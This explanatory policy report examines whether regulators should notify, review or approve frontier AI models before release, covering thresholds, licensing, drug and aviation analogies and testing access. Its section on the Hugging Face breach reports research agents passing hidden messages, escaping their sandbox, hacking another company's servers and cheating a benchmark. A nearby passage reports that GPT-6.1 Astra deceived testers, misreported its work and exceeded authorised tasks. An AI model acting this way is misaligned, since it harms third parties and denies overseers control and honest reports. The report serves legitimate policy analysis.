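# Should regulators approve frontier AI models before release? Notification, model-specific review and the capacity to enforce them

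## What does it mean to notify, review or approve an AI model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead in building them, according to the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Other companies also develop them, including Meta and Microsoft in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

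The abilities that make a frontier AI model useful to a programmer or a biologist can also help someone break into a hospital's network or make a weapon, so governments want to know about new models early. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observed that officials used to learn of a new system from its public announcement, or sooner if the company chose to tell them. Legislators and officials have since written or proposed many rules, which differ in how much say they give the government. People in the debate use "review", "testing" and "licensing" for very different arrangements, which causes a good part of the disagreement.

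Five public bodies appear throughout:

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* (CAISSI).
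- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence agency, and its director now decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities for special federal handling.
- The AI Office is the European Commission body that enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models.
- The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's testing body and a partner of CAISI in joint work that NIST lists.
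- California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's public safety and emergency management agency, receives the reports that state law demands of AI developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains.

### From a plan to a public model

A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will use before it starts, so a government can ask to be notified in advance. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform while the model learns, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2×10^25 FLOP. Belfield also sketches how a duty to notify might grow. Companies would first give notice of planned runs. Later they would submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. In time they might need a regulator's consent to start, as scientists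 already do for certain high-risk biological experiments.

Training takes months and uses a large share of a company's computers. During training, an outsider can learn little about the model but can learn something about how the computers are being used. Belfield describes proposals for auditors to receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres and to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be working on an unreported training run. The auditor can run this check without seeing what the chip computes.

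Testers then run dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether the model can do a specific harmful thing, such as break into a copy of a company network. Safeguards are measures that stop users from getting at such an ability or stop the model from misusing it. They include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, monitoring accounts for abuse and restricting who gets access. Capabilities and safeguards need separate tests, because a model that refuses to write malicious code may still be able to. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

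A developer's staff may use a model to write code or run experiments before any customer has access to it. Rules that apply only at release do not cover this internal use. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

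Many developers now release a model in two steps, first to a few chosen partners and then to everyone. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skill, so that its partners could fix their systems before the wider release. Whether the first step counts as a release depends on the rule. Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. Giving partners the model therefore triggers the duty to publish a report, but lending it to an outside evaluator does not. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies even earlier, providing for government access up to 30 days before the trusted partners get access.

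For general release, a developer can offer a model through a website or programming interface, or publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In the first case, the developer can later switch the model off. In June 2026 an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, as De Mooy (2026) recounts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Once the weights are published, anyone can keep a copy and no order will bring the copies back, so the last useful time to intervene is before release.

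### Thresholds of compute, capability and risk

A law must specify which models it covers, and "the most advanced of its time" gives companies little help in telling whether theirs are included. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a definition that is too broad burdens harmless models, while one that is too narrow misses dangerous ones. Three US states and the European Union have nonetheless adopted definitions.

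Most laws use training compute to decide which models they cover, according to the think tank Third Way. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explains that the EU AI Act's safety duties apply from 10^25 FLOP unless the AI Office grants a waiver. California's threshold is ten times higher, above 10^26 FLOP, and includes the compute used for later adjustments to the model. A model trained on 5×10^25 FLOP and sold in both places would therefore fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommends it only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. It suits that purpose because developers can measure it easily and forecast it early.

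A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. Executive Order 14409 uses one. Officials develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the NSA's director determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". This measures the danger more directly, but nobody can run the benchmark on a model that does not yet exist. A developer that cannot see the classified test also has to ask the government whether its model reaches that level, and the order provides for such inquiries.

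A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself, stated as a likelihood and a severity. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI equivalent might be that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Risk depends on safeguards and access as well as ability. A model that is excellent at hacking, but has good filters and is available only to ten vetted partners, may pose less risk than a weaker model whose weights anyone can download.

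Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the best in principle but too unreliable in practice, because nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. California's statute quantifies the severity of a catastrophic risk but not its likelihood. It defines such a risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

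### The steps from no duty to approval

Once a model falls under a rule, much depends on who has to move first and on what silence means.

| Step | Who must act | Who must prove what | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Nobody | Nobody has to prove anything | The developer releases when it likes |
| Public disclosure | The developer publishes a report | The developer answers for the truth of the report | Release goes ahead |
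| Notification | The developer tells the regulator | The developer answers for the truth of the notice | Release goes ahead |
| Model-specific review without a veto | The developer gives access and the regulator tests | The regulator has to find a problem and persuade the developer to fix it | Release goes ahead on the planned date |
| Power to stop | The regulator issues an order | The regulator has to justify the order | The model comes out and stays out |
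| Approval | The developer applies and the regulator decides | The developer has to show that the model is safe enough | Release waits, unless the law provides for default release |

Companies may make promises even when they have no duty to. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the signatories of a White House accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring their models' safety by the end of the year.

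California's law mainly combines disclosure with notification. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it releases the model, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. It must also tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. No official has to read any of this before release, but Kodama and Chen point out that a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own safety framework. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that covers models by capability, would also require developers to notify the federal government, with a seven-day deadline, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

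In a review, unlike a notification, someone outside the company examines the model. Review can be voluntary, as under Executive Order 14409 and CAISI's agreements, or compulsory. Whether it is compulsory is separate from whether the reviewer has a veto. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers sign to comply with the AI Act, relies on independent outside evaluators for most new frontier models and recommends giving evaluation teams at least twenty business days of access before release.

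If the government only has the power to stop a model, the developer can proceed until the government intervenes. A House bill introduced in July 2026, after a hacking incident involving an OpenAI model, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

Approval, also called licensing or preclearance, reverses the default, so a developer cannot release a model until the regulator consents. Executive Order 14409 states that it does not authorise such a system. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, the president could not have imposed one by that order anyway, because a permit system would need authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress.

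Some schemes fall between review and approval. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would make NSA review compulsory for covered models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and release would generally depend on carrying out its recommendations. This resembles approval, but the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

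Practice can also differ from the legal text. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, argues that the voluntary federal review has in effect become licensing. Its best evidence is that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the government's request, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, and launched it broadly only after officials gave what the news site Axios called a green light. The episode shows that a government request can delay a model, but the difference between review and approval depends on what happens to a company that refuses, which remains unknown.

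### One release under three rules

Suppose a company called Larkfield has trained a model, Heron, using 3×10^26 FLOP and plans to release it on June 1. Larkfield has learned from its own tests that Heron can find unknown flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants. The company has built a filter that blocks requests to find such flaws and believes it works, but an attacker can get past it by splitting the job into small, innocent-looking questions.

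Under a notification rule, Larkfield reports the training run when it begins and sends a summary of its tests in May. In the summary, Larkfield describes the filter as effective, because it believes that. Officials may read the summary closely and may doubt it, but they have no access to the model to test it and no grounds to delay its release. Larkfield releases Heron on June 1. The regulator learns of the weakness when an outside researcher publishes it or a criminal uses it.

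If the government can review a model but not block its release, Larkfield gives government testers access to Heron on May 2, including a copy with no filter. The testers confirm Heron's skill, spend the remaining weeks attacking the filter and discover the splitting trick on May 20. Larkfield can rebuild the filter and delay the launch to mid-June, or launch on time and promise a fix. Most companies would probably rather not launch with that finding on file with the government, but Larkfield can still decide to.

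Under approval, Larkfield submits a safety case that relies on the filter. The testers find the same trick, the case fails, and Larkfield can't release Heron on June 1 even if it disagrees with the finding. The company rebuilds the filter, the testers try again, and the model comes out in July. The water utilities that wanted to use Heron to find their own flaws also wait until July.

Suppose instead that the regulator has four testers and a queue of six models, and nobody examines Heron. Under notification or review, Larkfield releases Heron on June 1 with the weakness still in it. Under strict approval, Heron waits until a tester is free. With a default-release clause like the one in the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, Larkfield can release it with the weakness when the review period ends, after 30 or 60 days. In every case, Larkfield's engineers have been using Heron internally since March.

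## Why require approval of each model, and what speaks against it?

Of the three rules in the Heron example, only approval kept the model off the market until Larkfield had repaired the filter, but it also made the water utilities wait a month for a tool they wanted. Supporters of approval have to show that the repair justified the delay, and that a company that had seen the testers' finding could not be trusted to make the repair without needing approval.

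The idea of approving each model took its present form in 2023. That year Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, told a congressional hearing that AI needed a regime like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea at length. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that frontier models are hard to regulate for three reasons: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, users keep finding ways around safeguards, and the models spread quickly. One of their remedies was a government licence to release such a model widely, possibly supplemented by a licence to develop one. But they wanted licences only for activities that might cause large-scale harm and that lighter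 rules could not handle, and they thought licensing might be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023.

### Who pays for a catastrophe

A developer collects the revenue from a release but bears only part of the damage if it goes wrong. Suppose Larkfield is worth $20 billion and its model Heron has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. Larkfield can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $20 million, and a month's head start that brings in $100 million looks worthwhile to its shareholders. Other people bear the remaining $980 million of expected damage. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, suffered this kind of harm on a small scale in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into its servers during one of OpenAI's internal tests.

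Critics answer that courts can correct the imbalance, because a company will take care without an official's consent if victims can sue and the law makes developers carry insurance. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) notes that libertarian writers in particular take this view. It replies that lawsuits and approval operate side by side in many industries, so the merits of one do not rule out the other. Lawsuits are also limited here because victims cannot collect more than the company owns, and they would have to prove that a criminal's success came from one model and not another. Insurance works only if insurers can price the risk, and Koessler and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well.

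A regulator has no better estimate than an insurer, but it can act on a particular defect, such as the splitting trick in Heron's filter, without putting a price on it. However, Larkfield would not collect the full value of the repairs that utilities make with Heron's help, either, and an official who counts only the harm will hold back too many models. The argument justifies some outside check wherever the harm could exceed what the company is worth, but it does not settle whether that check should be a veto.

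### Weights that nobody can recall

Regulators of most products can order a recall. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve AI models much as the US government approves aircraft designs, opens with a recall from 1937. An American company had shipped 633 crates of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, without testing it for toxicity. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who brought back the 234 gallons that remained, but more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

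Once a developer publishes a model's weights, regulators cannot recall them. Anderljung and colleagues give examples of how quickly models spread. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then used LLaMA to build an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600, although later work found that the method did not fully reproduce the original's abilities. Even when a company keeps its weights private, rivals commonly match or improve on its results within one or two years.

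Those cases also support an objection to requiring approval. If rivals will reproduce a model anyway, the requirement only delays the moment when everyone has it, and meanwhile the public goes without the benefits of open weights. Anderljung and colleagues count cheaper access and independent academic research among those benefits and call open release an important public good. They reply that a delay can still be worthwhile. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program keep it quiet until the vendor has a patch ready, and a developer could likewise withhold weights until defenders have prepared. This argument supports a temporary hold better than a permanent refusal, and the hold helps only if someone uses the time to prepare.

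A check before release can also miss abilities that are discovered or added later. Users found, long after developers had released their models, that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers. Customers can train a model further on their own data or connect it to search engines and other tools. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that some abilities come to light only after about a million people have used a model. This favours a staged release for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can learn from early users and switch the model off if something goes wrong. The argument that approval is needed because release can't be undone is therefore strong for models with published weights and fairly weak for all others.

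### Competition, and the model that OpenAI shelved

A developer that spends an extra month testing a model can lose customers to rivals that don't, so competition encourages developers to skimp on safety. *Certified Safe* lists this among the reasons for regulating AI at all. If every developer must pass the same review, each loses less business by being careful.

However, there is evidence that companies hold models back on their own. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI shelved the model because in internal tests it was more deceptive than its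 predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks that testers had authorised without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

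No law required OpenAI to scrap the release, and it announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, about the worst time commercially. This is evidence of restraint, but several facts weaken it. *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, from Israel National News, reports that OpenAI had unveiled GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, had added two more GPT-6 models the week before, and told reporters that others would follow soon. Giving up an incremental version was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a generation would have been. The decision also came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, while officials and researchers were calling for stronger oversight, so calling it unprompted would be generous. OpenAI also set the safety bar itself, and outsiders don't know which two evaluations the model did badly on, so they can't tell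 whether another company would have stopped too.

Anthropic chose to give Mythos to selected partners first, but OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June because the government asked. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reports that the Chinese models GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI, and Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, came out with abilities close to those of the best American models but without the guardrails that stop the American ones from helping with hacking. One developer's caution does not stop another from releasing a model too soon. In September Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined other industry leaders in calling for a slower pace of development. This fits the competition argument, because companies that could comfortably slow down alone would have less reason to ask others to join them.

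### What a veto makes companies find out

Carpenter and Ezell observe that the debate about "an FDA for AI" has relied largely on vague metaphors, which they find understandable at an early stage but inadequate for discussing actual policies. They define approval regulation as the combined power to require tests before a company takes some step, such as selling a product, and to decide from the results whether the company may take it. Either power can exist without the other. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, for example, required developers to report certain test results but gave no one the power to refuse a release.

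Together the two powers change what companies do long before any official makes a decision. The regulator probably sets a higher bar than the company would set for itself, so the company runs more tests and uses methods the regulator accepts. Drug companies also make most of their money from their newest products, so even a profitable company will soon apply again and wants officials to think well of it. Most of the system's cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

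When the FDA approved drugs in 2008, companies committed to 85 further studies. Five years later, they had completed 26 of them and submitted eight for the agency's review. Carpenter and Ezell cite this to show that enforcing tests is hard even in medicine. It also suggests that a regulator loses leverage quickly once a product is on sale, so much depends on its power to veto the release. However, the figures cover only one year's drugs, and some of the studies may have needed longer.

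A regulator's veto could give frontier developers a reason to test harder, though they already run many dangerous-capability evaluations without one. In the Heron case, Larkfield believed in its filter and had no motive to search for weaknesses in it. The company would have tried much harder to break the filter if its launch had depended on convincing someone who doubted it. But extra tests help only if they measure the danger, and Carpenter and Ezell's first doubt is whether they do.

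### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug regulator relies on conditions that nearly always hold in medicine. Officials know what the product is and who makes it, they can see that trials are taking place, and they know roughly what can go wrong and can quantify the risks. Several of these conditions do not hold for frontier AI.

A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but a model changes. Its developer updates it, customers train it further, and other companies build it into software that gives it tools and memory or removes its safeguards. A regulator has to decide which of these changes produce a new product. If it counts too few, approvals become outdated, and if it counts too many, every customer with a fine-tuned copy will need to apply for approval. The unclear boundary between products also makes evidence harder to pool. Doctors can combine the experience of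 thousands of patients who took one molecule, but an incident with one company's modified model may reveal little about the next company's version.

The dangers of AI are also harder to describe than those of drugs. Liver damage is a standard risk of new drugs, and researchers have long-established ways to measure it and estimate its likelihood. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell draw on the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 about events that people can list but cannot assign probabilities to. AI may be worse, because nobody can be sure that the list is complete. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would, but testers mostly look for what they have already imagined. Before 2008, American supervisors ran stress tests on the big mortgage companies but did not test a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better under test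 than in use. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that being able to imagine the end of the world does not justify the strictest possible rule.

Finally, harm from AI can spread more easily than harm from drugs. A drug that fails its trials endangers hardly anyone, but thieves can copy an unreleased model and a rival can build a similar one, so the danger begins before regulators have an application to refuse. An attack that a model assists can also reach people in countries whose governments never approved the model, whereas a drug's side effects are limited to the patient. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international rules would matter far more for AI than they do for medicine.

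Carpenter and Ezell do not think these problems make approval impossible. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies can do it, and the data centres that supply the computing can see it being used, so regulators may be able to find the developers. The tests may also improve, as drug testing did. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government remove bad drugs from the market but not keep them off it. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works became mandatory only in 1962, after pharmacologists and statisticians had developed the trials needed to provide it. Carpenter and Ezell expect lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, to produce similar knowledge about AI. They also note that Europe, which used to approve drugs on weaker evidence than the United States, moved towards the stricter American standard.

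They acknowledge the weak point of this patient approach. Learning from mistakes suits harms that a society can recover from, but it may not be able to recover from the worst harms AI could cause.

### Certifying a model like an aircraft

*Certified Safe* proposes a process modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of each new type of aircraft. Before a training run above some large compute threshold, a company would apply for a training authorisation, giving details of the model, a timetable and an estimate of how the model's abilities would grow. The regulator would verify the company's safety and security measures. During training, the two sides would draw up a Certification Basis, a list of specific requirements that the finished model must meet, and the company would plan an experiment for each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and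 the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating the conditions for release and the safety duties that continue afterwards.

*Certified Safe* goes well beyond the 2023 proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, which treated control of development as a possible complement to a release licence and left open whether the government should license companies or activities. Under *Certified Safe*, permission to train is the first step, and each model is certified separately.

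The aviation pattern works better than the drug pattern for a product that is hard to define, because the regulator and the manufacturer write new requirements for each design. It helps less with uncertainty. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that someone still has to produce a list of requirements specific and complete enough to guarantee readiness, and reliable experiments to demonstrate each one. Engineers can do this for aircraft because they have studied crashes for generations and know how wings and engines fail.

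The proposal also cites aviation's safety record as support. American commercial aviation had two deaths between 2010 and the proposal's publication, with more than ten million flights a year. That count leaves out the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019 aboard the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. Certification is also only one reason flying is safe, along with pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation. The proposal's most urgent recommendations are therefore preparatory: better evaluations, a first specification of when a model is ready for release, and better ways to track computing.

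### A break-in before any release

Both proposals also cover development, because a model can do harm before release. The Hugging Face breach is an example. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that over May and June 2026 the company began training several research models that it never intended to sell. It ran them as agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, inside isolated virtual computers, many of which had no internet access. The agents could install software only through an internal package store. They found ways to leave notes for one another in the store and to make it fetch web pages for them.

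An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. On July 4 the agents' traffic took the store down, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its hacking evaluations without understanding the messages. One of these evaluations was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their rebuilt message board.

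From July 10, the agents got into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers, using previously unknown flaws and login credentials that users had left exposed online. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. Most of the agents had already found the correct answers by cheating in a simpler way, but carried on because they had read that the grader would also check how they got them, although OpenAI's version did not.

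Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the intrusion. According to a July update from OpenAI (2026), the model behind most of it was an internal research prototype that the company had never meant to release, so no regulator would have received an application. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, but OpenAI had reduced its refusals and switched off the usual filters for the test. A review of the public version, with its safeguards on, would have revealed little about how it behaved without them.

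A release review could have caught a public model that behaved the same way. OpenAI's testers found before release that GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its instructions, and government testers with enough time and access could presumably have found this too. Reviewers who could read the training records might have learned more. When OpenAI reviewed those records after the breach, it found that attempts to probe the test environment and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common as training went on.

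Requiring approval could even add to the danger. ExploitGym is the kind of test an approval regime would demand, and OpenAI ran it partly to decide which safeguards its models needed for deployment. If a veto makes companies test more, as Carpenter and Ezell argue, they will run more experiments in which a model with its safeguards off attacks software. *Certified Safe* would have the regulator verify security before training, but OpenAI had regarded its environment as highly isolated, and an inspector might well have missed the package store too. Anderljung and colleagues mention a closer comparison with American laboratories that keep dangerous germs, which must register, follow handling rules and accept inspections whether or not they sell anything.

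A duty to report the late-May sightings would have given outsiders six weeks' warning. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that any existing American law required a report even of the breach itself. California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident as one of the same four kinds of event, three of which involve actual injury or massive damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the breach may not meet that standard. European reporting rules may not cover the main model either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

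Helen Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) proposes that developers run their current pre-release tests on their best internal models instead, perhaps every quarter. Later, governments might place examiners inside the companies, as bank regulators do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, unintentionally supported this view when explaining the Astra decision. She said that the company wants its development to be safe throughout, but has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A release gate therefore puts officials at the point where the developer, by its own account, is already most careful. The gate still has a purpose, because criminals outside the company can use a model only once it is released, and the breach is little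 evidence of how well a gate would work against them.

### Delay, incumbents and models from abroad

Strict safeguards can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found while it was still investigating the attack. The leading American models refused to process the attack data because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, which also let it keep the data on its own systems. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, said afterwards that defenders need tools close to the frontier within hours, and that a vetted application programme is too slow. No regulator had imposed those refusals, but developers who needed an official's consent would have a strong reason to make their safeguards stricter, and the people waiting for a model would include those who protect hospitals and power stations. Officials also have a motive to be slow, because they get far more blame for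 a product that kills people than for one that arrives a year late. A government with a veto could also withhold approval for reasons unrelated to safety.

Requiring approval may benefit established companies. Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator has expertise, and that a regulator without it may come to depend on the industry it oversees. They suggest subsidies for smaller developers, independent advisers and a waiting period before officials take jobs in the industry. Several heads of AI companies have publicly supported approval, which could reflect sincere concern or a wish to limit competition. *Certified Safe* points out that the requirement would cover few companies, since the most capable models already cost over $100 million to train in 2024. This answers the worry about start-ups in general, but not about the few challengers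 just behind the leaders, for whom months of waiting for approval could decide whether they catch up.

Models from countries that don't require approval are a bigger difficulty. The United States could forbid companies to sell Kimi K3 without approval, but people could still download its weights. In the worst case, the government holds up American models with good safeguards while Chinese ones with fewer safeguards spread freely. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, said after the breach that his company's agents already achieved similar results without the latest models. Supporters of approval can answer that the most dangerous abilities should appear first in the leading models, so requiring approval for those gives defenders some warning. If other developers are four months behind, that warning lasts at most four months, minus the time the model spends in review.

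### The First Amendment

American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get official permission before they speak. Whether that suspicion extends to AI models depends on whether releasing one counts as speech, and the closest precedents concern computer code.

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and it counted posting source code on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption program, sued. In 1999 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects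 source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) a third agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did when run.

Defenders of approval would rely on *Corley*. They would argue that nobody writes a model's weights or can read them as an argument, and that a regulator who tests for hacking ability cares about what the model does. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Opponents would answer that researchers publish weights to share their work with other researchers, much as Bernstein wanted to do. This is awkward for approval, because the safety case for a veto is strongest when developers publish weights, which is also the kind of release that most resembles publishing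 code.

Courts might also restrict the approval procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must carry the burden of proof, decide quickly and leave the final decision to a judge. In 2002 the Court exempted content-neutral permit systems from those requirements. If judges treated AI approval like film censorship, the government would have to prove promptly that a model is dangerous, rather than the developer having to show that it is safe. Congress could still pass such a law, but it would work much more like a power to block a release than like approval.

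## How would a regulator judge whether one model is safe enough?

An adequacy assessment is a judgment about whether one model's safeguards are sufficient for the dangers it poses. For Heron, someone would have to weigh the model's hacking skill against the filter around it, whether the law required Larkfield to prove that the model is safe or officials to prove that it is dangerous.

Judging whether a model is safe enough takes seven steps. The assessor decides which harm to examine and how much risk of it to accept, tests what the model can do, tests whether the safeguards hold, and combines the results in a written argument called a safety case. Someone who did not write the argument then looks for flaws in it, someone decides whether to release the model, and the decision is reopened when the model changes. Makers of medical devices follow similar steps under international standards.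 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds unresolved problems at every stage of risk management.

### Which harm, and how much risk of it

Testers cannot check a model for harm in general, so they start from a scenario. For Heron, the scenario might be that a criminal group with ordinary programming skills and no experience of industrial equipment uses the model to find an unknown flaw in a water plant's control software, then cuts off a city's supply. From this, the testers can work out whom to imitate, what tools to use and which help from the model would let the attack succeed.

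The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires every company that signs to examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large numbers of people; and loss of human control over a model. Each company must also search for other dangers itself. That search is a weak point because, according to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their models.

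The code leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. For each of the four dangers, the company defines measurable tiers of ability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains why using them keeps the risk acceptable. It must add a safety margin in case the tests missed something or a safeguard fails. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 works similarly. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before the company deploys a model at the "High" level, and requires them during development too for a model at the "Critical" level. The two levels describe abilities, but someone still has to judge what "sufficiently" means.

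Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The standard is demanding for a young industry, and the scores cover companies' written policies rather than their practices. They still matter because a regulator may find no limit in Larkfield's policy precise enough to check Heron against. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one relaxes its standard, the others may relax theirs. A regulator that wants a firm limit would have to set it, at least for the worst dangers, which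 is partly a political decision about how much risk the public should bear.

### What the model can do

Criminals will try to get the most out of a model, so testers have to as well. They need a copy without refusals or filters, and the tools that an attacker would connect to it. Under the EU code, testers should be at least as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in their scenario.

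How much they can draw out depends on their access, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort into three levels:

- With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- With grey-box access, they also see part of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word.
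- With white-box access, they can examine the model's internal activity in full and train it further themselves.

Testers also need information, such as what data the model learned from, what the company's own tests found and how the safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates and white-box access for cases such as release decisions that depend on the results. Every review under an approval rule would inform such a decision.

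In practice, outside testers often get black-box access, little technical information and days instead of weeks to run their tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private testing group, had less than a week, compared with the 20 business days that the EU code recommends. Charnock and colleagues do report some improvement, including longer tests and more access to models' written reasoning.

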